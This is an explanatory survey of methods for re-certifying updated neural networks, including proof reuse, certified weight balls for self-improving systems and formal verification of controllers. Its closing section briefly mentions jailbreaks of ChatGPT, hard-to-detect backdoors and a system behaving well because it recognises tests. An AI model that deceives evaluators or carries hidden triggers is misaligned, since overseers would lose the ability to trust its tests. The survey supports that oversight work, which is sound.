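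IVAN's geometric mean speedup was 2.4x for the image classifiers and 3.8x for ACAS Xu. The largest speedup was 43x, for a property whose verification time fell from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds because IVAN pruned a tree of 345 nodes to 28. That gain was unusual, since 83 of the 100 properties in the same test sped up by less than 1.2x, though those 83 took only about 16 seconds in total. Properties that took more than ten seconds to verify from scratch gained more, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.1x across the experiments. This helps re-certification, because a few hard properties account for most of the verification time.

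The researchers also changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10% to find out when the old proof stops helping. The table gives the speedups for the image classifiers; a value below 1 means IVAN took longer than verifying from scratch. The rounding columns compare total verification times, while the random columns average over 100 properties.

| Network | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
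|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43x | 2.02x | 1.65x | 1.57x | 0.87x |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09x | 1.71x | 1.97x | 0.57x | 0.57x |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52x | 1.78x | 1.29x | 1.09x | 0.69x |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87x | 1.53x | 1.42x | 1.08x | 0.96x |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21x | 1.25x | 1.32x | 1.06x | 1.05x |

Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8 bits, and it left more of the old proof usable on every network. With random changes of 10%, four of the five networks took longer to verify than from scratch. For the convolutional MNIST network, changes of 5% were enough to make verification take about 1.75 times as long as from scratch. The old tree no longer resembled the one needed for the new network, so IVAN began with splits that helped little and then had to add others.

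These random changes are a harsh test. Ugare and colleagues point out that changing every weight by even 2% alters a network more overall than rounding, pruning or fine-tuning does, since those methods often affect some layers much more than others. But their experiments did not include a retrained network, so the operator would have to measure whether the van's Monday update behaves like the table's 16-bit column or its 5% column.

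A bad match between the old tree and the new network can delay an approval but cannot produce a false one, because the verifier still has to settle every leaf with the new weights. The operator could limit the delay by running an ordinary verifier alongside IVAN and taking whichever answer came first, though this would require extra computing.

For one restricted kind of update, the researchers worked out in advance how much change the old tree can tolerate. Suppose that only the last layer changes. Let $\delta$ be the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. The old tree is certain to work for the new network, with no further splits, if

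$$\delta \le \frac{|LB|}{\lVert C\rVert_2 \cdot \eta}.$$

Here $LB$ is the lower bound, or safety margin, that the old proof established. The vector $C$ contains the coefficients that define the property, and $\eta$ is the largest possible length of the vector of signals entering the last layer. Stronger signals reduce the permitted change in the weights because they multiply that change.

An invented but plausible example has a margin of 0.5, a vector $C$ of length 1 and signals of length up to 20, which gives a permitted change of 0.025. If the last layer has 250 weights and all of them change equally, each can change by about 0.0016. Margins are likely to be small in practice, because branch and bound stops working on a case as soon as its bound reaches zero.

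Within this limit, the theorem in effect certifies a small region of last-layer weights. It doesn't apply when earlier layers change, because the effects pass through every later ReLU, and it covers only plain reuse, without reordering or pruning. Ugare and colleagues leave a bound for the complete method to future work. An operator who retrains every layer therefore has no guarantee beforehand that the old tree will help.

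### Looking for failures first

IVAN doesn't consider which of the old leaves is most likely to fail. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Olive, a tool that uses the old proof to estimate how likely each leaf is to contain a counterexample for the new network, and checks the most likely ones early. If one leaf of last week's proof cleared zero by 0.1 and the others cleared it by 5, it makes sense to start with the leaf that cleared it by 0.1.

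Olive's greedy version always goes to the most suspicious case, while its balanced version also tries others because the old proof may be a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 1,445 verification problems from 15 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the updated network violated the property, and did about as well as IVAN when the property held.

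This difference is to be expected, because a single counterexample is enough to reject a network, and checking the likeliest cases first can find one sooner. To issue a certificate, the verifier must settle every case, so the order makes little difference to the total work. A gate that used Olive would therefore reject bad versions sooner but would not issue certificates any faster. That could still help a lot if a self-improving system proposes many faulty candidates for each good one. The van's operator would also benefit, since a counterexample found on Monday afternoon leaves most of the week to correct the network.

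### Templates from the middle of a network

Another way to reuse a proof is to keep a result from partway through the network. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) introduced this method for updated networks in a tool called FANC. FANC speeds up incomplete verifiers that compute bounds layer by layer.

In the paper's small example, one input lies between 0 and 0.1 and the other between 0.3 and 0.4. A unit in the next layer adds the two and multiplies by 5, so its value lies between 1.5 and 2.5. Another unit subtracts the second input from the first and multiplies by 5, which always gives a negative value, so the ReLU turns it into zero. The verifier has to show that, after the remaining layer, the first output is always larger than the second.

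FANC draws a box around the original input's values at the middle layer and enlarges it as long as the remaining layers still guarantee the property. The final box, called a template, might, for example, allow the first unit any value between 1 and 3. To check similar inputs later, the verifier first computes their range of values at the middle layer. If that range fits inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

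Suppose an update changes one of the weights from 5 to 6. The first unit's range becomes 1.5 to 2.6, which still fits the template. But the template was proven only for the old later layers, and the update may have changed those too. FANC therefore adjusts the template until it is valid for the new network, which takes much less time than generating a new one. The adjusted template can then be used to answer many questions about the same image, such as what happens when an attacker covers a patch of it in any of several hundred positions.

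The researchers measured FANC against DeepZ, the incomplete verifier it is built on. On networks with rounded weights, the median speedup was 1.55x and the largest was 4.1x. The tests covered patches, changes to a few pixels, rotation and brightening. On networks with 10% to 90% of their weights removed, the median was 1.48x and the largest was 2.8x. FANC proved exactly as many properties as DeepZ, so the speedup did not reduce precision. These medians aren't comparable with IVAN's higher averages, because the two tools accelerate different kinds of verifier on different properties.

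### How often a template fits

A template helps only if many questions fit inside it. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. They asked many questions about a single network, each about a different way of disturbing the same image. Because they did not update the network, their results bear on version changes only indirectly, but the results do explain why templates work well in some settings and fail in others.

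The explanation depends on stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable for a given range of inputs if its incoming value is always on the same side of zero. The verifier can then treat the neuron exactly. If the value can fall on either side, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to approximate it, which widens the bounds in every later layer.

A template that contains a query must allow every neuron at least as wide a range as the query does, so any neuron that is unstable in the query is also unstable in the template. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons and ten queries each make 15 of them unstable. If the same 15 are unstable every time, one template can cover all ten queries with only 15 unstable neurons. If each query makes a different 15 unstable, the template has 150 unstable neurons, and its bounds are probably too wide to prove anything.

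Das and colleagues measure this overlap by the share of neurons in a layer that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a chosen fraction of the queries. They tested networks of seven layers with 200 neurons each, using 100 images per network. In the first layer, the share usually dropped steeply as they raised the required fraction, and few queries fitted the template. In later layers, it dropped less and more queries fitted. The measure doesn't always predict the fit well. In some CIFAR-10 networks, many neurons in the early layers were jointly stable, but few queries fitted the template because the ranges of values differed too much from query to query.

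This creates a dilemma about where to place a template. Early in the network, a match saves a lot of work but rarely happens. Late in the network, matches are common but little work remains to be saved. The researchers express the trade-off in a formula for the speedup $S$, which can be written as

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,\dfrac{L-k}{L}}.$$

The network has $L$ layers and the template sits at layer $k$. The match rate $\rho$ is the share of queries that fit inside a template. The overhead $c$ is the time spent making and searching templates, as a fraction of the ordinary verification time. $c$ rises with the number of templates and falls with the number of queries, because the time spent making templates is spread over more queries. The formula assumes that every layer takes equally long to check.

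Take a network with seven layers, a template at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1. Each match saves five sevenths of the work. If 80% of the queries match,

$$S = \frac{1}{1.1 - 0.8 \times \tfrac{5}{7}} \approx 1.89.$$

If only 10% of queries match, the speedup is about 0.97, a slight slowdown. Reuse breaks even at a match rate of 14%. Moving the template to layer 6 would leave only a seventh of the work to save, and verification would be 4% faster even if every query matched.

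The slowdowns also occurred in practice. Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries on each of several networks, with templates at the fixed layers that earlier work had chosen by hand. On a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, no query matched, and verification ran at about 0.9 times its normal speed. Certified training, which optimizes a network to keep the verifier's bounds tight, generally raised match rates, so FANC's results on robustly trained networks may be better than it would achieve on ordinary ones.

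The researchers' tool, FastCert, first runs 200 sample queries per image to estimate the match rate at each layer. It then decides whether to use templates and, if so, how many and where. On average, it was 1.13x faster than the earlier template method, and its best speedup over using no templates was 2.10x. Where templates could not help, it reduced the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6%, nearly the largest reduction possible in those cases.

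The obstacles are probably greater when the network changes. In this study, a template stayed valid for every query because the layers after it never changed. After retraining, a template can fail because the new network's values fall outside it or because the new later layers no longer guarantee the property for everything inside it. Trying a small sample first would be just as sensible for updates, so the operator could test the old proof on a few of the van's properties on Monday morning and start from scratch if it didn't help.

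### Changes that leave nothing to reuse

IVAN requires the old and new networks to have the same architecture, because each branch of its tree refers to a particular ReLU and has no meaning for a network without it. If the van's engineers add a layer, IVAN has no defined way to extend the old tree to the new network. If they also add a camera, the network has new inputs, and the old property no longer describes all the conditions under which it operates.

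Keeping the architecture doesn't guarantee that the old proof will be useful. If engineers retrain the same design from a new random starting point, the neuron that responded to obstacles on the left might now have another role, and a different neuron might respond to those obstacles. The old tree would still divide the inputs into a complete set of cases, but there would be no reason to expect those cases to be easier to settle than any others. Ugare and colleagues similarly state that proofs cannot be transferred between two arbitrary networks, and they limit FANC to updates that keep each layer's outputs close to their previous values.

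*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) also reuses earlier verification work, but for different queries about the same network rather than for an updated network.

Proof reuse works best for frequent, small updates, such as rounding the weights or perhaps light retraining. It helps least with the larger changes a self-improving system might make, such as building a successor with a new design. The operator could then keep the list of required properties if the inputs and outputs still meant the same things, but the verifier would have to prove each property from scratch.

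## Certifying a range of weights before the update is made

Proof reuse starts only once the new weights exist. Engineers can also prove the property in advance for a range of weights around the current ones. An update that stays inside the range then needs no new proof, and the gate only has to check that the new weights are within it. The limit that Ugare and colleagues derived for last-layer changes defines a small range of this kind.

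Such a range requires some slack in the property. The tiny network from before is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-wx$, with $w=1$ and $x$ between −1 and 1. The original property, that the output is never negative, fails for any $w$ above 1. A looser property lets the output fall as low as −0.1. When $x$ is negative, the output is $-wx$, which is never negative as long as $w$ isn't. Otherwise the output is $(1-w)x$, which stays at or above −0.1 as long as $w$ is at most 1.1. One proof therefore covers every $w$ from 0 to 1.1, and retraining could move $w$ to 1.05 without further verification.

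### Interval neural networks

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) extends this idea to whole networks. The method replaces each weight with an interval, so that a weight of 2 might become the range from 1.9 to 2.1, and computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. This output range contains the output of every network whose weights lie in the intervals, so if the whole range satisfies the property, each of those networks does too.

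Wider weight intervals allow larger updates but loosen the bounds on the output. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies an input of 1 by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and its value reaches the output by two paths that cancel. Every network in the range outputs exactly 0, but interval arithmetic treats the values on the two paths as unrelated and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Doubling the width of the weight interval doubles this error, and eventually the error is too large for the verifier to prove a property that is true.

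Wei and Liu tested the method on a four-layer network that predicts a person's movements from recent velocities, as a robot working near people might need to do. The network kept learning through 100 small updates, and Wei and Liu set the interval range at five times the largest change in a single update. Verification from scratch took 11.55 seconds on average. Reusing the old division of the inputs into cases cut this to 3.90 seconds, and adding interval networks cut it to 0.43 seconds.

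When training changes only the last layer, a verifier can store the range of values that enter that layer instead of recomputing the earlier layers. Wei and Liu call this incremental computation. Together with the other two methods, it reduced verification time from 11.40 to 0.12 seconds.

Using intervals reduced accuracy only slightly in this test, but none of the methods produced a full certificate. The verifier settled 93.7% of the input set from scratch and 93.1% with interval networks. An operator couldn't certify the van with 7% of its operating domain unverified. More computation can close the gap. In another test, raising the number of cases from 400 to 600 increased the coverage without intervals from 70% to 100%.

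The weights eventually drift out of any fixed interval. Wei and Liu suggest building the next interval network in the background while the current one still applies. This works only if the next network is finished before the weights leave the current interval. Faster learning makes this harder, and it also reduced the speedup in their tests.

### Finding the largest safe box

A set of intervals, one for each weight, forms a box in the space of possible weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest box they can certify. When training moves a weight outside its interval, they set it to the nearest permitted value. The gate therefore trims an update that leaves the box instead of rejecting it, though trimming may also remove the improvement. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

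As the search went on, it mostly widened the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The largest box was therefore not the most useful, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues save several boxes during the search and choose among them later. Their bounds also loosen with depth, so the early layers of a deep network may be practically frozen.

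Their guarantee concerns average accuracy, which they estimate from a sample and then correct for sampling error. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the correction to an error rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.039.$$

The bound computed on the sample must therefore be no higher than about 6.1% to guarantee an error rate of at most 10%. Such a guarantee could support a claim about how often the van's network errs on typical roads, but it could not show that the network always brakes when it must.

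In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) certify a stricter property in small grid worlds such as Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole. They list every state in which some action is dangerous, and the actions that are safe there. They then compute a box of weights within which the network's preferred action is safe in all the listed states, and keep later training inside that box.

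Anisimov and colleagues contrast this with shielding, a form of runtime assurance that overrides unsafe actions. A shield can keep the agent out of the holes even when the network no longer avoids them on its own, so the failure can go unnoticed. This is a good reason to certify the network as well. But their certificate covers only the original task. If the holes move, the old list of dangerous actions no longer applies, and the agent needs a new certificate or a shield that can detect the new holes.

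### The Lipschitz ball

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) uses a ball instead of a box. As an alternative to gates based on trained classifiers, Scrivens proposes a gate that accepts any new weights $\theta$ within a distance $r$ of weights $\theta_0$ already verified as safe.

The radius depends on a safety margin $m$ and a sensitivity $L$. The margin is the smallest distance between the robot and any obstacle when the verified controller runs through a fixed list of scenarios. The sensitivity is a Lipschitz constant, which means that a weight change of length $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$ shifts the robot's path by at most $L\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$ at any moment.

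Suppose that at some moment the old controller would have put the robot at point $p_0$ and the new one puts it at $p$. Let $o$ be any point on an obstacle. By the triangle inequality, going from $p_0$ to $o$ by way of $p$ can't be shorter than going directly:

$$d(p_0,o) \le d(p_0,p) + d(p,o).$$

The left side is at least $m$, and $d(p_0,p)$ is at most $L\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert$. Hence

$$d(p,o) \ge m - L\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert,$$

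which is positive whenever $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert < m/L$. The radius is therefore $r = m/L$, and a gate that accepts only weights within it is sound for the listed scenarios, provided that $L$ really is an upper limit.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot moves across a square area with three circular obstacles, controlled by a network with 240 parameters. Scrivens tried 5,000 random controllers on 100 pairs of start and target positions and kept the one with the largest margin, 0.326. To estimate the sensitivity, he changed the weights in 300 ways, recorded the largest effect and multiplied it by 2.5, which gave 44.57. The radius is

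$$r = \frac{0.326}{44.57} \approx 0.0073.$$

If all 240 weights change equally, each can change by about 0.0005. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes of roughly this size, with no false acceptances. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

The ball excludes many safe updates. Scrivens's ordinary random changes to this controller were about 21 times longer than the ball's radius, so the gate would have rejected practically all of them, although about 19% of them were safe.

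### Moving from ball to ball

In a separate experiment with a network of the same size, Scrivens used optimisation to improve the controller as much as possible inside one ball. Over five runs, its score rose by 2.95% on average, and the weights ended up 95% of the way to the edge.

To go further, the system needs a new ball. Scrivens calls the procedure chaining:

1. Measure the margin and sensitivity of the current controller and compute a radius.
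2. Improve the controller with small steps, accepting only those that stay inside the ball.
3. Take the best accepted version and verify it again on all the scenarios.
4. Use it as the centre of the next ball.

The same kind of controller improved by 10.4% with ten balls. But in the run reported in detail, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050 and the radius from 0.050 to 0.007, because the robot's faster routes passed closer to the obstacles.

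Scrivens also tested chaining on Reacher, a standard simulation in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. With 496 parameters and ten balls of 40 steps each, the average reward rose by 4.31 points over five runs. The run reported in detail started at about −12. Here the margins and radii grew, which Scrivens takes as a sign that improvement made the system safer. But he had defined a safe controller as one with an average reward of at least −20, so any improvement in reward counted as an improvement in safety.

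The version with physical obstacles is a better test, but its results are weaker. The reward still rose by 3.21 points, but in the reported run the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and progress stopped after about six balls. In one of the five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe controllers out of 400 proposals. A sound gate would have accepted none, so the estimated sensitivity must have been too low or the margin too high.

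The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model with 7.6 billion parameters. It used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so only about 1.26 million parameters could vary. A model counted as safe if it passed a test of ten adversarial prompts. Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed within the current ball, whose radius was 0.0110. The other 42 left it, and each triggered the prompt test. The model passed every time, and the new weights became the centre of the next ball. In total, the weights moved 234 times the radius of one ball, and prompt testing took about 21 minutes instead of about 100.

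### How reliable the radius is

The guarantee depends mostly on $L$, which can be obtained by measuring the effect of trial changes (sampling) or by deriving a limit from the equations (an analytical bound). The table compares the two methods for simulated robots with networks of different sizes.

| Parameters | Margin | Sampled $L$ | Analytical $L$ | Sampled radius | Analytical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
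| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 0.0629 | 0.0090 |
| 768 | 0.477 | 9.32 | 560.3 | 0.0511 | 0.00085 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 0.0346 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 0.0238 | 0.00003 |

The analytical radius, which Scrivens describes as provable, shrinks almost 300-fold, mainly because the analytical sensitivity rises steeply. The sampled sensitivity barely changes. Large networks may be far less sensitive than the analytical bound allows, or random sampling may miss the directions in which they are most sensitive.

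The sampling may well underestimate how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights. In a space of 17,408 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 1/132 of its length along any one direction. If a network is highly sensitive in a single direction, random trials will usually show a small fraction of the effect, and a safety factor of 2.5 is too small to correct for this. Scrivens also checked the balls with random changes, which could miss the same directions.

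Training does not move the weights in random directions either. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that language models have a "safety basin", a region of weights around the original in which they remain safe, and that fine-tuning moves a model out of it. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin by moving the weights along two random directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) contrasts fine-tuning with random changes within the basin, which leave safety intact. A sensitivity measured in random directions may therefore be much too low for the updates a self-improving system would make.

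Sampling can support a weaker guarantee. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how safe Qwen2.5-7B remains on average when random noise changes its weights. It then derives a lower bound on safety after fine-tuning, which depends on how far the weights have moved. This guarantee describes average behaviour under noise, not the behaviour of every model within a given distance of the original weights.

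Scrivens computes the tighter analytical bound by following the sensitivity along the original controller's path, but doesn't explain why the sensitivity couldn't be higher elsewhere in the ball. For the 240-parameter system, this method gives a sensitivity of 112, and a cruder formula gives 3,227. With the margin of 0.326, those values would reduce the radius from 0.0073 to about 0.0029 or 0.0001, so the headline figure of 0.0073 is supported by tests but not certified.

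Reported radii also vary widely between experiments on networks with 240 parameters. Sampling gives 0.0073, 0.026, about 0.040 and 0.050 in different parts of the paper, and the companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, reports 0.0208. The controllers, scenarios and estimates of $L$ differ, so an operator couldn't apply a radius from one experiment to another.

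The language-model result is the least secure. Scrivens acknowledges that it depends on an estimated sensitivity and that ten prompts test the mechanism, not the safety of a deployed model. When he repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final version was unsafe, with a score of 0.98. Scrivens argues that the procedure works with any safety test, since the ball accepted a similar share of steps in both runs. But the run could have ended with an unsafe version only if the ball accepted an unsafe model or the procedure kept a model that had failed the test.

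The margin is doubtful too. Scrivens set it at 1.0, apparently the full pass rate. If one failed prompt makes a model unsafe, as the score of 0.98 suggests, a model that passes all ten prompts has a margin of only 0.1, and the radius should be ten times smaller. A pass rate also changes in jumps, so strictly speaking no finite $L$ can bound how fast it changes.

Scrivens is the sole author of both preprints, and their results need independent replication. Some figures also conflict. For example, one preprint reports an average of 1.4 false acceptances per run, but six false acceptances over five runs, all in the same run, average 1.2.

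### How much improvement fits

The triangle-inequality argument is valid, so its practical value depends on how large a ball of weights engineers can certify by proof. The 2.95% improvement was obtained with a ball whose sampled radius was about 0.040. The analytical radius for a network of that size is 0.0021, about a nineteenth as large. If the improvement is proportional to the distance the weights move, the improvement available within the provable radius is about 0.15%.

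In a model with 17,408 parameters, if every weight changed by the same amount, that amount could be no more than about 0.0000002 for the model to stay within the certified ball. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 16 bits, the mildest update in the IVAN experiments, would typically change each weight by dozens of times that amount. For language models, the companion paper derives sensitivities from a formula and estimates that 11.6 training steps fit within a ball for a two-layer toy model, but only 2.3 for a 28-layer model the size of Qwen-7B.

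The certified range can be larger if only some of the weights are allowed to change. When Scrivens allowed changes only to the time constants of the 240-parameter controller, which set how quickly its units respond, the sampled radius grew 37-fold. Last-layer tuning benefits from a similar restriction. A certified range can therefore accommodate small corrections and light adaptation, but it can't cover a successor with a different architecture, because that successor's weights don't lie in the old network's weight space.

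Chaining balls together covers longer distances, but each new ball is itself a re-certification, because it needs a new margin, a new sensitivity and a check of its centre. Using balls makes re-certification less frequent. The Qwen run, for example, needed 42 prompt tests instead of 200.

That saving matters most for a system that acts while it learns, since every intermediate version has to be safe. But the van's network learns in the depot, and only the finished version drives on Monday. Its operator doesn't need to certify the intermediate versions and could spend the whole week verifying the one that will drive.

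## Which safety properties can be proved for a network

If the van's operator spends the whole week verifying the network that will drive on Monday, the value of the certificate depends on which properties verifiers can prove, and for what size of network.

The annual verification competition gives a good idea of the range. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 25 sets of tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 tasks in total. α,β-CROWN won both years. The network sizes below come from the 2026 tasks. Researchers considered these problems worth setting, but the tools may not be able to solve all of them in the time allowed.

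### What verifiers can prove today

Many of the tasks concern local robustness, the claim that small changes to a particular input do not change the network's answer. One set uses three networks that recognise German road signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. Given a photograph of a sign, the verifier must show that the answer stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 tasks range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, and the time limit averages 20 minutes per task.

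A robustness proof covers very few of the images a camera might capture. In another set of tasks, each of 3,072 pixel values may change by up to 1/255 of its full range in either direction. These allowed images make up less than one part in $10^{6000}$ of all possible images. Most possible images are meaningless noise, but future images of road signs will almost certainly fall outside the allowed set too. The proof also shows only that the network's answer stays the same across the allowed images, not that the answer is correct.

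Rules about inputs and outputs cover more cases, because engineers can state them for a whole range of speeds and distances. One example is "Brake whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres". The competition applies ten such rules to the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. Collins Aerospace contributed networks of up to 262,000 parameters that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. One type of rule for these networks requires the estimate to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within specified ranges.

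A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some networks in the competition have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can divide a two-dimensional input region into small squares and check each one, but this approach is infeasible for a network with 150,528 inputs.

The 2026 competition also introduced a format for writing properties that allows a single property to refer to several networks. This could be useful for re-certification. For example, the van's operator could use a verifier to try to prove that the week 13 network always brakes at least as hard as the week 12 network in the same situation, without specifying how much braking is enough.

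Closed-loop verification covers what these proofs leave out, the feedback loop in which each command changes the van's speed and the speed changes the next input. In one set of tasks, the verifier has to prove that a network keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy and must keep falling as the drone settles. The network has 275 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. A second small network simulates the drone's physics. Researchers trained it to imitate the equations of motion, so the proof applies to that approximation and not directly to the equations.

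Other closed-loop tools compute every state that a vehicle could reach within a fixed time, so their guarantees cover only that period. Some tools can also handle larger networks by using statistical methods, but these give only probabilistic guarantees, which count here as test evidence rather than a certificate.

### Safety without a time limit

A safety guarantee lasting ten seconds is of little use to a van that drives all day. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) remove the time limit by splitting the proof into a part about the physics, which doesn't involve a network, and a part about the network, which doesn't involve the passage of time.

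The physical part starts with a control envelope, a rule that says which commands are acceptable in each state without choosing among them. The braking example from the discussion of Simplex can serve as an illustration. Let $d$ be the gap to a stationary obstacle and $v$ the van's speed. The brakes slow the van at $b = 5$ m/s², and the controller acts every $T = 0.1$ s. The van can still stop as long as

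$$I(d,v):\quad d > \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The envelope permits a command with acceleration $a$, between −5 and 2 m/s², if the van could still stop after carrying it out for one interval:

$$C(d,v,a):\quad d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

The formula assumes that the van does not stop within the interval. At 10 m/s with a gap of 10.5 m, the van cannot hold its speed under the envelope, because that would need 11.0 m, but it can brake at 3 m/s², which needs about 10.4 m. Full braking passes the test whenever $I$ holds, so the van always has a permitted command. Each permitted command leads to another state in which $I$ holds. By induction, a van that starts in such a state and obeys the envelope never hits the obstacle.

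Teuber and colleagues write such arguments in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with continuous motion, and check them with a theorem prover. They also reuse envelopes that other researchers have proved safe.

The remaining task is to show that the network obeys the envelope:

$$\text{for every } (d,v) \text{ that satisfies } I:\quad C\big(d,v,f(d,v;\theta_k)\big).$$

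This is a complicated but ordinary input-output rule. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier confirms that the network obeys it, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, for unlimited time. This suits a network that changes every week, because the proof about the envelope remains valid as long as the brakes and the engine stay the same, and only the network has to be verified again.

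The condition $C$ contains squared terms, but ordinary verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers' method, Mosaic, replaces the curved boundaries with straight segments that leave out no unsafe case, then passes the pieces to an ordinary verifier. This approximation can produce false counterexamples, but an exact solver can check the original condition near each one. The check needs only as many variables as the network has inputs, because a ReLU network is linear near any one counterexample. In the aircraft study below, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, while a naive way of splitting the problem could have produced up to 39 trillion.

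That study examined eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs and is used after a different previous advisory. With the other aircraft in level flight, two of the networks passed, in 17 and 21 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the pilot had been climbing on the system's advice, and the network reversed the advice and caused a near collision six seconds later. Mapping all the unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network, though the first counterexample appeared within 84 minutes for each. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, a partial analysis found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

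The researchers also trained a controller to steer a simulated airship in the wind. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail. An operator who saw only test results would probably have approved it.

These 270-ReLU networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified. They report that earlier work on unlimited-time safety in similar settings handled networks of no more than 30 neurons. Local robustness verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but each proof covers a tiny part of the input space.

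### From braking to "does no serious harm"

Verifiers cannot today prove the claims people want for a general AI agent, such as "it does not deceive its users" or "it does not cause serious harm". The size of the network is only part of the reason.

Nobody has a formal statement of either property that would work for a general agent. "The van never hits an obstacle" can be written as a condition on one number, the gap. But deception depends on what the system represents as true and what it leads someone else to believe, and neither is an output that a verifier can bound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which advocates formal guarantees for advanced AI, concedes that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

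Language models could help turn requirements written in ordinary language into formal ones, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck for agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Incorrect translations often have valid syntax, so a verifier will accept them and may prove the wrong property. For example, if a model translates "if an obstacle is near, brake" as "if the van brakes, an obstacle is near", a network that never brakes will satisfy the translation.

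The percentages should not be taken as a general error rate, because they come from a single benchmark and PDDL mostly describes tasks, whereas safety rules often state what must never happen. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, and only eight of the 38 studies focus on specification.

Even with a good definition of harm, a proof would need a model of the world that predicts which actions lead to it. The van's envelope needs little more than the braking force, the engine's acceleration and the control interval, but an agent that sends emails would need a model of how the recipients react. Cameras pose a smaller version of this problem, because no formula connects an aircraft's position on a taxiway with every pixel of the picture it will see. One set of competition tasks gets round this by putting an image-generating network in front of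 the controller, which reduces the inputs to two for position and heading and two for variations in the scene. The resulting proof applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the generated pictures match what its camera sees.

The remaining obstacle is scale. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, appear in only a few sets of competition tasks. One set mixes them with other image-generating networks, which have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The set designed to test verifiers on transformers consists of two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component with another. Qwen2.5-7B, the model in Scrivens's largest experiment, has about 100,000 times as many parameters as these classifiers. It also feeds each word it produces back into its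 input, so a claim about a whole conversation covers hundreds or thousands of passes through the network.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues think these obstacles justify a large research effort. They propose a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than absolute, and it can use several specifications if no single one seems adequate.

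Dalrymple and colleagues expect that stronger guarantees for advanced systems will have to come from proofs and models of the world, largely because testing is weak. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A system might even behave well during tests because it recognises them.

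Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for the strictest form of re-certification in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They said that anyone who wants to be sure that an advanced AI never lies or invents bioweapons must state these as formal requirements and run only versions that provably meet them.

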